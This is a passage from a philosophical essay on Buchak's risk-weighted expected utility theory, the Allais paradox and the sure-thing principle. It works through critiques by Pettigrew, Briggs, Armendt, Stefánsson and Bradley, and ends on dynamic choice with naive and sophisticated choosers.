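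Two people may have the same utilities for money and agree on all the odds, yet one may think it best to secure a decent minimum and the other to keep a very large prize within reach. The risk function represents this difference in strategy. In Buchak's view it is neither a belief nor a desire. A low value of r(0.5) doesn't mean that the person expects bad luck or that she dislikes risk as she might dislike noise, although some philosophers do count attitudes to risk among the things a person values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares choosing a risk function to dividing goods among one's possible future selves. A person with a convex r gives extra weight to the selves who turn out worst off.

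On this account, an expected utility maximiser also has a strategy, r(p) = p. Buchak thinks that defenders of expected utility, who let people choose their own ends, must explain why everyone has to share this strategy.

A defender of expected utility theory who defines a person's utilities by her choices may say that her utilities and probabilities settle every choice, leaving her nothing else to decide. But someone who takes A and D has no utilities under this definition, so to criticise her the defender has to argue for the axioms themselves. Buchak, like Allais, still has to show that the axiom this person breaks is optional.

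### What the representation theorem shows

Buchak's representation theorem identifies where the two theories' axioms differ. They share several conditions, including that preferences form a complete and transitive ranking and that an act which does at least as well in every state is at least as good. They differ over what we can infer from the trade-offs a person accepts. Suppose someone has these preferences between bets on a fair coin:

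| First bet | Second bet | Her preference |
|---|---|---|
| Heads $10, tails $150 | Heads $0, tails $170 | Indifferent |
| Heads $110, tails $150 | Heads $100, tails $170 | Indifferent |
| Heads $10, tails $50 | Heads $0, tails $70 | Indifferent |
| Heads $110, tails $50 | Heads $100, tails $70 | Prefers the second |

In every row, the first bet pays $10 more on heads and $20 less on tails. In the first two rows, going from $0 to $10 on heads makes up for the same loss on tails as going from $100 to $110. Expected utility theory's axiom of unrestricted trade-off consistency requires two improvements that are equal in this way to be equal in every other gamble too. Since she is indifferent in the third row, she would have to be indifferent in the fourth.

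REU requires this consistency only among comonotonic acts, those whose payoffs rank the events in the same order. Tails pays more than heads in the first three rows, but heads pays more in the fourth, so her preference there doesn't violate the requirement. She could, for example, value every dollar equally and have r(0.5) = 1/3. The worse side of the coin then gets a weight of 2/3 and the better side 1/3, which produces all four preferences. Taking $20 from the better side to add $10 to the worse side leaves her no worse off, but taking $20 from the worse side to add $10 to the better side makes her worse off.

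Another axiom, strong comparative probability, means that her views about which events are more likely don't change with the prizes. If she would rather have the better of two prizes on one event than on another, she must have the same preference for any other pair of prizes, whatever the rest of the gamble pays. So she can't think a side of the coin is more likely to come up when it pays less.

According to the theorem, anyone who satisfies the REU axioms ranks acts by their risk-weighted expected utility. Only one probability function and one risk function fit their preferences, and only one utility function does once we have chosen its zero and unit. The proof combines a result by Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker with one by Machina and Schmeidler. Given the axioms that the two theories share, unrestricted trade-off consistency implies both of the conditions that replace it in REU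 theory, so every expected utility maximiser also satisfies the REU axioms.

Each function is based on a different kind of preference. We learn a person's probabilities from which events she would rather bet on, her utilities from the trade-offs she accepts among acts whose outcomes rank the events in the same order, and r from how much she must get elsewhere in a gamble to make up for a loss in its best event. A defender of REU can therefore answer those who think utility has no meaning apart from choice. Even on their view, choices can show whether a coffee drinker gets little from a second cup or wants to be sure of the first.

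Briggs points out that the theorem also has the weaknesses of the Savage framework it builds on. It assumes that a person has preferences over an implausibly rich collection of acts, and it does not allow for acts that affect how likely the states are. Expected utility theorists who follow Savage have the same problems.

### Must r be the same for every choice?

A person who satisfies Buchak's axioms has the same risk function for all her choices, whatever the stakes. Armendt doubts that rationality requires this. He imagines that Ohio makes drivers keep to the posted speed limit, while California lets them depart from it however they like, as long as they do so in the same way on every road. California's law is more lenient, but a driver could still ask why she has to be consistent across roads.

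In Armendt's main example, one gamble offers a gain of 10 units of utility with probability p and a loss of 10 otherwise. Gaining 10 units is like getting an unexpected $100. A second gamble has the same probabilities, but the stakes are a billion units, and losing is something like a slow death by torture. According to REU, each gamble is better than staying at 0 exactly when r(p) is above 1/2. If r(p) = p², p must be above about 0.71. Someone who would accept the small gamble at 75% must therefore accept the large one at 75%. Armendt asks whether it would really be irrational to be more cautious about the second.

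A defender of REU can't explain so much caution about torture just by setting its utility below minus a billion. Utility has already been measured separately from caution, through trade-offs among acts that rank events in the same order. Armendt reports another reply from Buchak's book, that if people used different risk functions for different kinds of gamble, it would be hard to explain how they could compare gambles of different kinds, as the axioms require. He is not persuaded, because a single norm might allow more caution when more is at stake.

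Armendt also asks which axiom forces r to be the same everywhere. Comonotonic trade-off consistency seems largely responsible. It applies to all acts whose outcomes put events in the same order, whether they involve pocket money or torture, and someone who became more cautious as the stakes rose would generally violate it. Expected utility theory is just as uniform, because it weights each outcome by its probability, and a 75% chance is the same chance whatever the prize. But Buchak lets each person decide how much a 75% chance should count, so she needs a further reason why that weight must not depend on what the person stands to lose.

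## Does the sure-thing principle bind a rational person?

If rationality requires the sure-thing principle, nobody can rationally follow a curved risk function, however well it fits the Allais choices. Savage thought the principle hardly needed an argument and introduced it with a story.

### The businessman

A businessman is deciding whether to buy a piece of property, and he thinks the next presidential election matters to the purchase. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win. So he buys without knowing who will win. His reasoning follows the sure-thing principle. Savage wrote that he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance", except perhaps the demand for a consistent ranking.

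Savage then stated an axiom, P2, that differs slightly from the businessman's reasoning. The businessman compares two acts, buying and not buying, whereas P2 relates four, as Pawitan and Lee point out. P2 requires that replacing the outcomes two acts share must not change the preference between them. The Allais choices violate this condition. Most decision theorists now use "the sure-thing principle" to mean P2. Savage used the businessman's story only to motivate the axiom, because his framework had no terms for what a person knows.

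How much the story supports P2 depends on what remains uncertain after the election. If knowing the winner tells the businessman exactly how the purchase will turn out, he compares two certain outcomes in each case. His reasoning is then ordinary dominance, which Allais and Buchak both accept. But if interest rates will still be uncertain after the election, he compares two gambles in each case, and his reasoning requires dominance among gambles. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, prove that for anyone with a complete and transitive ranking, dominance among gambles is equivalent to P2. Dominance among certain outcomes is equivalent to a different axiom of Savage's, and neither axiom implies the other. Baccelli and Hartmann suggest that when theorists call P2 the stronger of the two, they mean that it is harder to defend as a norm.

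An REU maximiser rejects dominance among gambles. The person described earlier has r(p) = p² and assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If she knew that one of tickets 1–11 would come up, she would be choosing between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The gamble would be worth r(10/11) × 2, or about 1.65, so she would take it. If she knew that one of tickets 12–100 would come up, she wouldn't care which option she had. By the businessman's reasoning she should choose B over A, but she chooses A.

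This is uncomfortable for Buchak, because knowing who will win an election still leaves a property's value uncertain. Her theory rejects the reasoning in the story on its natural reading, yet people readily accept it. Her best reply is that a person who knew more would be choosing between different gambles. If she knew that one of the first eleven tickets would be drawn, $5 million would be the likely result. Among all hundred tickets, it is a 10% chance on top of an almost certain million, and the 1% risk of nothing counts for more than the extra prize.

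### When the act influences the event

The businessman's reasoning also requires that buying the property not change either candidate's chances of winning, a proviso Savage left unstated. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed the election to one for mayor and supposed that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, adds that the businessman expects a Democratic mayor to be a disaster for the city. Say the property is worth 10 units of utility to him whoever wins, a Democratic mayor would lower his utility by 100, and buying raises the Democrat's chances from 40% to 60%. Whoever wins, he will be better off owning the property. But buying has an expected utility of −50 and not buying has one of −40, so he should not buy.

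Jeffrey restricted the principle to events that are probabilistically independent of the acts. Pearl thinks this excludes too much. Men may be more likely than women to seek some treatment, for example, although the treatment doesn't change anyone's sex. Pearl requires only that the act not influence the event. Allais's problems satisfy this condition, because choosing a gamble has no effect on which ticket comes up.

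Pearl derives the amended principle from the fact that an act's expected utility is a weighted average of its expected utilities in the separate cases, with the same weights for both acts. The derivation is correct but assumes expected utility theory. In REU, an event's weight also depends on how its outcomes rank among the act's possible outcomes, so it can differ between two acts even when the probabilities are the same. The derivation therefore gives an REU maximiser no reason to change her mind.

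Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, gives a reason to doubt the principle that doesn't involve caution. A time traveller wants to save the library of Alexandria. She knows that one of two generals has orders to burn it, and she knows from history that it burns. Stopping either general is therefore evidence that the other had the orders. Under orthodox causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they would bring about, the act she should choose changes as she changes her mind about what she will do. Gallow proves that, given some mild assumptions, any theory whose recommendations stay fixed must violate the sure-thing principle, even for someone who is neutral about risk. This doesn't vindicate the Allais choices, since choosing a gamble is no evidence about which ticket will come up, but it does give some philosophers an independent reason to give up the principle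 in its general form.

### Savage corrects himself

When Savage first saw the problems, with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million, he chose A and D himself. In *Allais's Paradox*, he considers the objection that such reactions discredit the principle, and answers it by restating the gambles as the lottery with a hundred numbered tickets.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how Savage reconsidered his choices. His choice makes no difference in either problem if one of tickets 12–100 comes up, so he considered only tickets 1–11. With those tickets, both problems offer a choice between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he still chose A over B but now chose C over D as well. In reversing that second preference, he wrote, "I have corrected an error", though he admitted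 that his original choices still attracted him.

P2 does not determine which of the two choices to change, so Savage's taste for the certain $500,000 decided the matter. The REU maximiser with r(p) = p² prefers the ten chances in eleven of the larger prize, so if she reasoned as Savage did, she would reach the opposite result, keeping D and giving up A.

Savage explained what he meant by an error with the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems small next to such sums. But the man realises that if he already had the car, he would not pay $93.85 for a radio. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the same psychological effect is at work in both cases. A 90% chance of nothing looks much like an 89% chance, while a 1% chance looks very different from no chance. People tend to make the first comparison when they read the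 original wording of the second problem, and the second when they see the tickets. Dietrich and colleagues find Savage's reasoning coherent, but they also find that he never explains why one comparison is correct and the other mistaken.

The radio is a poor parallel in any case. The man pays the same $93.85 for the same radio however he thinks about it, so only the description changes. In Allais's problems, the other 89 tickets pay a fortune in one problem and nothing in the other. A person who defends A and D thinks this difference matters, but Savage begins by setting it aside. His choice indisputably makes no difference if one of those tickets comes up. The dispute is over whether he may therefore ignore them.

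### Can outcomes that never occur together affect each other?

Samuelson argued that the prizes on some of a lottery's tickets should not affect the value of a prize on another, because a person can't receive them together. Milk may be worth more to her if she also has tea, since she can have both. But if ticket 1 comes up, she gets its prize and not ticket 50's, so in Samuelson's view neither prize can make the other better or worse.

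No one enjoys two of a gamble's prizes at once, which rules out the most familiar reason why the value of one thing depends on another. But it doesn't follow that the value of each prize is independent of the others, because the gamble as a whole has a worst case and a spread before any ticket comes up. Allais's claim about complementarity concerned the whole gamble.

A defender of Samuelson can ask why a person should care now about a guarantee or a spread, when she will have only a prize once the ticket comes up. If she likes feeling secure while she waits, that feeling is part of the outcome, and an expected utility maximiser can count it too. Buchak answers that the guarantee matters as a feature of the means a person chooses, not as something the person receives. She accepts that part of a gamble then has no fixed value as a means apart from the whole gamble. She argues that calling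 this inconsistent would beg the question, because the two theories disagree about whether equally good parts are interchangeable. This is a fair defence, since Samuelson's argument does not show that the parts of a gamble contribute independently to its value, but Buchak's answer does not show that they interact.

### The argument from estimates

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues from the accuracy of estimates rather than from an intuition about shared outcomes. He treats the value a person gives an act as an estimate of the utility it will actually produce, and asks how accurate such estimates can be.

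Buchak illustrates the argument with a fair coin. A bet on heads pays 100 units of utility if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, a bet on tails does the reverse, and declining to bet gives 50 for certain. An expected utility maximiser values all three options at 50. An REU maximiser with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25 and declining at 50. Both think that heads and tails are equally likely, and the argument also treats these probabilities as estimates, of 1 for whatever turns out true and 0 for whatever turns out false. To measure the total error, we square the distance between each estimate and the truth and add up the results. If the coin lands heads, the errors are:

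| Estimate | EU maximiser | REU maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads (truth: 100) | 2,500 | 5,625 |
| Bet on tails (truth: 0) | 2,500 | 625 |
| Declining (truth: 50) | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilities of heads and tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5,000.5 | 6,250.5 |

If the coin lands tails, the two bets change places and the totals stay the same. So the REU maximiser's estimates are further from the truth however the coin lands. More generally, Pettigrew proves that whenever someone's values for acts are not expected utilities, some set of estimates that fits expected utility theory is closer to the truth in every state.

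Buchak first points out that the REU maximiser's set of estimates is worse in every state, but her act is not. She declines to bet, and neither bet does better than declining in both states. Her individual estimates are not worse in every state either, since her value of 25 is closer to the truth than 50 whenever the bet loses. Her total is larger because the errors are squared, so being 75 units out instead of 50 adds more to the total than being 25 units out instead of 50 removes.

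The more accurate estimates can also require strange beliefs. If the bet on tails is removed, the expected utility maximiser's estimates are no longer more accurate in both states, because they are further from the truth when the coin lands tails. Some expected utility estimates are still more accurate in both, but they belong to someone who thinks this fair coin has only about a 25% chance of landing heads. Buchak notes that the more accurate set of estimates need not preserve a person's beliefs, and leaves open whether this defeats the argument.

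She objects mainly to weighting all errors equally. An REU maximiser cares more about what happens when things go badly, so she also cares more about errors in those cases. Suppose an error about a bet counts three times as much when the bet loses as when it wins, matching the weights of 3/4 and 1/4 that r(p) = p² gives to losing and winning the coin bet. Leaving the probabilities aside, the REU maximiser's total error is then 7,500 in either state, against 10,000 for the expected utility maximiser. This measure favours the REU maximiser because it is built from her own risk function. But equal weighting favours the expected utility maximiser in a similar way, so we can't use either measure to settle which of them values acts correctly.

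Buchak also denies that the value of an act is an estimate. We want a decision theory to rank acts as means to our ends, and a good ranking need not consist of accurate forecasts. I think this is the reply that matters, and it works. An REU maximiser asked to forecast what the bet on heads will pay can say 50, like anyone else, and still prefer not to bet. Her forecasts are then as accurate as the expected utility maximiser's. Pettigrew would need to show that she must also rank her options by those forecasts, and he cannot show that from accuracy alone. Buchak concedes, however, that an REU maximiser cannot regard the values that guide her choices as attempts at accuracy in the ordinary sense.

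### Solving a decision in parts

Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, describes a more practical problem. A person is thinking of buying a frozen yoghurt that may be cursed. It may also come with a free topping, which may contain the additive E212. If the yoghurt is cursed, buying it has a utility of −50, −30 or −45, depending on the topping. If it isn't, the utilities are 10, 30 and 15. Not buying has a utility of 0. An expected utility maximiser can average the utilities for a cursed yoghurt, do the same for an uncursed one, and then solve a problem with only two states. Briggs objects that an REU maximiser can't do this, because the value she places on one part of an act can depend on the rest.

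In Allais's problems, the effect is large enough to reverse a choice. On tickets 1–11, B and D both pay nothing on ticket 1 and $5 million on the other ten. For the REU maximiser with r(p) = p², this part of the gamble is as good as getting the same prize on all eleven tickets, where that prize has a utility of 1.65 if the other tickets pay nothing, as in D, but only 0.95 if they pay $1 million, as in B. A million has a utility of 1, so she takes the gamble in the first case and the million in the second. No single value for this part of the gamble could account for both choices.

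Buchak replies that Briggs overstates the difficulty. An REU maximiser can value two parts of an act separately as long as their outcomes do not overlap in the ranking. Every cursed yoghurt is worse than every uncursed one, so she can work out how much the cursed cases contribute without knowing the details of the others, provided the probability of a curse stays fixed. She can't divide the problem into yoghurts with a topping and yoghurts without one, because both groups mix good and bad results. Buchak thinks this is right, since a sensible person would worry about the curse before the topping. The same test applies to the tickets. In B, the $1 million on the other 89 tickets ranks between the nothing and the $5 million on the first eleven, so she can't value the two groups of tickets separately.

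This is a good answer for the yoghurt, but it helps less with separating one decision from the rest of a person's life. Someone considering a small bet is also uncertain about her job, her health and her savings, and the bet's results combine with those larger uncertainties. As in the earlier example with eleven levels of wealth, an REU maximiser may refuse a favourable small bet when her wealth is fixed but accept it when her wealth is uncertain. An expected utility maximiser who values every dollar equally takes the bet in both cases and can ignore her other risks. The REU maximiser has to decide how much of her life to include in the decision before she can tell whether the bet is worth taking.

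## Are attitudes to risk part of what a person values or of how she reasons?

In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) imagine two people, Ann and Bob, who value every dollar equally and agree that a coin is fair. Ann would pay up to $5 for a bet that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails, but Bob would pay no more than $3.

One explanation is that Bob wants something that Ann doesn't, such as leaving less to chance. His caution is then one of his values, and a full description of the outcomes would include it. Another is that he wants the same things as Ann but reasons badly about how to get them. Buchak thinks they want the same things and both reason well, because rationality lets each of them decide how much a chance of a benefit should count. In her terms, Ann has r(0.5) = 0.5 and Bob has r(0.5) = 0.3.

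The right explanation of Bob's caution matters to anyone who advises him or decides for him. We usually defer to other people's tastes but correct their mistakes in arithmetic, and it isn't obvious whether his caution is more like a taste or a mistake.

### Writing caution into the outcomes

The most familiar way to redescribe an outcome is to include regret or disappointment, but a cautious person need not feel either, so a general redescription has to work without them. In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), Pettigrew provides one by assigning utilities to outcomes paired with the acts that produce them, so £50 from a safe option and £50 from a risky one can differ in utility.

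To find the utility of a pair, he takes the weight that the outcome has in the REU formula, divides it by the outcome's probability, and multiplies the original utility by the result. Buchak works through a gamble with three outcomes for a person with r(p) = p²:

| Outcome | Probability | Utility | Weight in REU | Weight ÷ probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.3 | 3 | 0.51 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
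| Middle | 0.3 | 5 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Best | 0.4 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

With the old utilities, the gamble's REU is

(0.51 × 3) + (0.33 × 5) + (0.16 × 6) = 4.14

With the new ones, its expected utility is

(0.3 × 5.1) + (0.3 × 5.5) + (0.4 × 2.4) = 4.14

The totals must be equal because the second calculation multiplies by the same probabilities that the redescription divided by. The method works for anyone whose preferences satisfy Buchak's axioms, so Pettigrew concludes that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that her theory allows.

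Buchak had considered a very similar method in her book and found that it failed when two outcomes were equally good. If the middle outcome is split into two, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and a utility of 5 each, either can be ranked first. If the likelier one is first, its utility is multiplied by 1.2 and the other's by 0.9. If it is second, its utility is multiplied by 1.0 and the other's by 1.3. The same outcome would then have two different utilities. Pettigrew avoids this by grouping equally good outcomes together, which multiplies both utilities by 1.1, and Buchak accepts that he has answered her objection.

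Pettigrew also thinks the new numbers make psychological sense. A cautious person who gets the best outcome knows she was lucky, so she values it less than if it had been guaranteed. If she gets the worst, she was always certain of at least that much and also had a chance of more, so she values it more than if she had simply been given it. Whether she values the middle outcome more or less depends on how cautious she is. With r(p) = p³, its utility is multiplied by 0.93, because she was not sure enough of doing that well. His claim about the worst outcome is hard to believe, because people who have just missed two better results are mostly unlikely to value the worst one more for that reason.

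Buchak points out that the new utilities rank the best outcome last, although the person would rather have it for certain than either of the others. She thinks a defender might live with that, but the ranking also changes with the scale. The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can subtract 3 or 5 from all the original utilities without changing anything about the person:

| Original utilities | New utilities | New ranking, from the top |
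|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 | middle, worst, best |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 | middle, best, worst |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 | best, middle, worst |

All three rows represent the same preferences among gambles, so if there is a fact about how much she likes each outcome as a result of this gamble, the new utilities can't be measuring it. Pettigrew's explanation of the worst outcome fails too, because in the first row she values that outcome more as a result of the gamble than as a gift, but in the last row she values it less.

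He could reply that the new utilities have no meaning individually and need only reproduce her choices. She can never choose between the best and worst outcomes of this gamble, so no choice could reveal which she prefers. This reply lets him keep the arithmetic, but he has to give up the claim that her caution is a value. If she wanted a lucky win less than a guaranteed one, we should be able to say how the lucky win compares with other things she wants.

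Buchak also objects that utility should measure a person's ends, whereas these pairs mix ends with means. Pettigrew answers with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It is neither irrational nor immoral to think that a prisoner's death is worse if one kills him oneself than if a firing squad does, so a person may care about the act as well as its result. This is true, but Buchak already describes outcomes so that they include everything the person cares about, so the two deaths are different outcomes on her theory too. Pettigrew still has to show that everyone with a curved risk function cares in this way about how she got her £50.

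### Desires about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley offer a more natural version of the idea that caution is a value. On their view, a person can have desires about chances themselves. She may want a 50% chance of $100, just as she may want $100. If every dollar is worth the same to her and she wants that chance less than $50, she is averse to the risk itself. Plotting how much she wants each chance of $100 gives a curve that works much like a risk function, but it describes her desires.

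Such a curve can have a different shape for each good. A professional gambler may care only about average winnings in the casino and still be very careful with his health. Separate curves describe people better than Buchak's single risk function, which, as Armendt complained, must apply to both pocket money and torture.

Buchak argued that the risk function doesn't represent a desire, because we try to make the world fit our desires but not our attitudes to risk. Stefánsson and Bradley replied that Bob does try to make the world fit his caution. He turns down bets, hedges the ones he holds, and prefers a world in which he has $5 to one in which he has the bet.

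The reply shows that Bob has preferences among bets and acts on them, which Buchak never doubted. Ann also arranges her bets to suit the weight she gives to chances, so by the same test her habit of maximising expected utility would count as a desire. Buchak can say that both want money and that their preferences among bets come from their strategies for getting it. To settle this, we need to know whether Bob wants safety for its own sake.

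Another part of Stefánsson and Bradley's theory suggests how to tell whether attitudes to risk belong to a person's values or to her reasoning. Expected utility theory requires the value of a chance to be proportional to its size, so that a 50% chance of a prize is worth half as much as the prize. Stefánsson and Bradley prove that this amounts to not caring about the chance of an outcome once you know whether it happened. In their example, a person learns that she has won a lottery, and then that her chance of winning was one in ten billion. If she meets the requirement, she doesn't care about the second piece of news, except for what she can infer from it about other things. They regard the requirement as a claim about what is worth wanting, not as a condition of consistency, so in their view someone who does care about the chance isn't contradicting herself.

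A person can plausibly care about what the chances were even after the outcome is known. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss an example from the economist Peter Diamond in which Robbie and Bobbie have equal claims to something that only one of them can have. Many people would toss a coin rather than give it to one of them directly, even if they don't mind who gets it. If Robbie wins, Bobbie has still had a chance, and that can matter to someone who cares about fairness.

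Bob's bet seems different, because once he has won $10, he may be just as pleased with it as Ann would be and not mind at all that he might have lost. If so, his caution was about how to pursue money, and it is misleading to count a desire about chances among the things he wants. But if winning by luck would please him less, Stefánsson and Bradley describe him correctly, and there are probably people of both kinds.

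### When every choice fits

Describing outcomes more finely also threatens to make expected utility theory empty. Someone who would rather have $20 than $10, but prefers a coin flip for $10 to a coin flip for $20, seems plainly unreasonable. Yet she is maximising expected utility if we give "$10 from the first flip" a utility of 1 and every other result of either flip a utility of 0.

The same trick works for any ranking of acts. Give each act a number, with higher numbers for the acts she prefers, and assign any probabilities you like. Each outcome belongs to only one act, so you can choose utilities for an act's outcomes that average out to its number. But then we can't infer her probabilities from her choices, or use her utilities in one problem to predict what she will do in the next. Buchak calls this the proliferation of beliefs and desires.

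Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, make a similar complaint about an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but when the largest is missing she takes the smaller of the two that remain. She breaks the rule that removing an option she didn't choose should not change her choice. If we redescribe each slice by the other slices on offer, she no longer breaks the rule, but only because the two sets of slices then have no options in common. Baccelli and Mongin say that this saves the rule only trivially. They also find that existing theories of regret and disappointment, when applied to the Allais choices, can preserve the independence axiom or reproduce the choices, but not both.

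Pettigrew's redescription avoids this emptiness by tying the utility of every outcome-act pair to the utility of getting the same outcome for certain, using a single risk function. The two coin flips have the same probabilities, so the flip for $20 must rank higher. But this restriction comes from Buchak's theory. The people he counts as expected utility maximisers are the ones she counts as REU maximisers, and they may choose A and D. His redescription therefore doesn't help a defender of expected utility show that those choices are mistaken.

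Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This works well in the easy cases. Nothing about the first coin flip makes its $10 better than the other flip's $20, so the person who prefers the $10 still violates the theory. The guest doesn't violate it, because politeness is a good reason to care whether a slice is the largest on the plate.

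To apply Broome's principle to Allais's problems, we have to ask whether it can be rational to prefer getting nothing in D to getting nothing in B. Someone who would bitterly regret losing a certain million perhaps has a reason to. But for someone who would feel no regret, the two outcomes differ only in which gamble led to them. Choosing A and D is consistent with expected utility theory if it is rational to care about that difference, and violates it otherwise. We therefore have to decide whether her caution is reasonable before we can apply the principle. Broome accepts that a theory of rationality must judge some preferences directly. He argues that without such judgements even transitivity would rule nothing out, because we could remove any cycle of preferences by redescribing the outcomes.

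Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, objects that Broome misidentifies what is irrational. Someone might prefer x to y, and pay a little to get x, although rationality requires her to be indifferent. Broome's principle treats x and y as the same outcome, so by paying she violates expected utility theory. Schwarz replies that she does exactly what she should do given her desire, and that we should say the desire is irrational. He would allow any redescription and accepts that any behaviour then fits the theory, which he uses only as a general account of how goals and beliefs lead to action. This is consistent, but it means that the theory can't be used to criticise anyone's choices. An opponent of the Allais choices would have to argue that the desires behind them are irrational.

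### Caution as an error or as a strategy

Those who think Bob is making a mistake can let him want whatever he likes. If he hates the suspense while the coin is in the air, that suspense is part of the outcomes, and his low price may be sensible. But they hold that once the outcomes include everything he cares about, each must count in proportion to its probability. If nothing in the outcomes explains his price, he has misjudged what the bet is worth to him.

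Savage judged his own Allais choices in this way. Pettigrew agrees that probabilities are the only correct weights, which he argued from the accuracy of estimates, so he has to count caution among a person's values. The position gives expected utility theory some content, since it rules out A and D for a person who has no further desire that would justify them. But it depends on the sure-thing principle, and the arguments for that principle have not shown that she must accept it.

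Buchak counts people as rational when they have consistent values and reason consistently to realise them. One may wonder why a way of reasoning should be up to the individual, since we don't let people choose their own rules for weighing evidence, however consistently they apply them. Buchak can answer that someone who weighs evidence badly will tend to have false beliefs about the world. Bob's low price for the bet doesn't involve any false belief about the coin.

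### Acting on someone else's attitude

Suppose a friend has to decide whether to buy the coin bet for Bob at $4 and can't ask him. If Bob's caution is one of his values, the friend shouldn't buy the bet, just as he wouldn't order Bob a dish that Bob dislikes.

Values can still be criticized. Bob may be cautious only because he expects a loss to upset him for weeks, when he has always forgotten his losses by dinner. Broome and Schwarz also allow that a desire can be irrational in itself. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that caring about chances is consistent, but people can consistently want foolish things. Still, the friend would need a reason to think this particular desire is misguided, beyond the fact that he wouldn't share it. Expected utility theory doesn't supply one if the desire is already part of the outcomes.

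If Bob's caution is an error, the friend serves him better by buying the bet. Bob values every dollar equally, so by his own valuation of money, an even chance of $10 is worth $5. The friend may still decline to buy it out of respect for Bob's right to make some of his own mistakes, even if he sees no merit in Bob's caution.

Correcting someone's Allais choices is harder, because a friend can't tell from the choices alone which of the two she should change. To find out, he would need to measure her utilities separately from her caution. Buchak's theory offers a way to do this, so he might have to rely on Buchak's account of caution to remove it.

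If Buchak is right that Bob's caution is a permissible strategy, buying the bet for him would replace his strategy with Ann's without correcting any mistake. But this still differs from overriding his values. If the coin lands heads, Bob has $10 that he values as much as anyone would, whereas a person who gets a dish he dislikes has something he never wanted. So one might think that we owe respect only to a person's values, and that whoever acts for him may pursue them in any reasonable way.

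Even if a person's attitude to risk is part of how she reasons and not one of her values, it seems that others should respect it when they act for her. Suppose a woman who likes to leave for the airport three hours early asks a friend to drive her, and he sets off with only just enough time. They catch the plane, so she gets everything she wanted from the journey, but she can still complain that he had no business running that risk on her behalf. She was entitled to decide how much risk to run in pursuit of her own ends, provided that her way of deciding was reasonable. A rationally permitted way of handling risk therefore has nearly as strong a claim to respect as a value. It may be more open to argument, because the friend can urge her to leave later without asking her to want anything different.

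Bob's friend can't tell from Bob's choices alone which of these cases Bob is in. Anyone who satisfies Buchak's axioms can be described either as an REU maximiser or, with Pettigrew's outcomes, as an expected utility maximiser, and both descriptions predict the same choices. The friend would have to learn things about Bob that his bets don't reveal, such as whether nearly losing his $10 would make him enjoy it less.

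## Do people who violate expected utility defeat their own plans?

A cautious attitude like Bob's causes no obvious trouble for someone who chooses only once. Critics of the Allais choices say the trouble starts when a person has to choose again after some of the uncertainty has been resolved. She will then abandon her plan or pay to stop herself from abandoning it, and either way she can end up worse off whichever ticket comes up.

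### The first problem in two stages

Suppose the draw in Allais's first problem happens in two stages. The person first learns whether the ticket drawn is numbered 12–100, which has a probability of 0.89. If it is, she gets $1 million. If it is numbered 1–11, she chooses between $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A plan to take the million gives her the same chances as option A, and a plan to gamble gives her those of option B.

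The REU maximiser described earlier has r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes. Before the draw, she values the safe plan at 1 and the risky plan at 0.9901, so she plans to take the million. If one of tickets 1–11 then comes up, she values the gamble at about 1.65 and the million still at 1, so she would rather gamble. She can't say that the news changed her mind, because she made her plan for exactly this case. Her utilities and risk function haven't changed either. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities prefers the gamble at both times.

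How much this reversal harms her depends on how she chooses. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito traces the usual distinction between naive and sophisticated choosers to the economist Robert Strotz, who wrote in 1956 about consumers whose tastes change over time. A naive chooser follows whatever plan looks best at the moment and does not ask whether she will keep to it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and picks the best plan that she will carry out. In an example by the economist Peter Hammond, someone would most like to try an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but once he is addicted he won't want to stop. A naive chooser therefore becomes an addict, while a sophisticated one foresees this and never starts.

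Suppose the lottery's organisers have entered the REU maximiser for the gamble, and each change to her entry lowers her utility by 0.005. If she is naive, she switches to the million before the draw, because she values switching at 0.995 and keeping the gamble at 0.9901. If one of tickets 1–11 is then drawn, she switches back and loses another 0.005.

If she is sophisticated, she knows that she will gamble when the time comes, so leaving the choice open is worth only 0.9901 to her. She will therefore pay up to 0.0099 units to anyone who removes the later choice and guarantees her the million. With a fee of 0.005, the possible results are:

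| What she does | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays to switch, then pays to switch back | −0.01 | 1.99 | 0.995 |
| Leaves her entry on the gamble | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pays to remove the later choice | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Keeps the choice and takes the million | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both choosers follow dominated strategies. On every ticket, the naive chooser does worse than if she had left her entry alone, and the sophisticated chooser does worse than if she had kept the choice and then taken the million.

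### From the tree to the independence axiom

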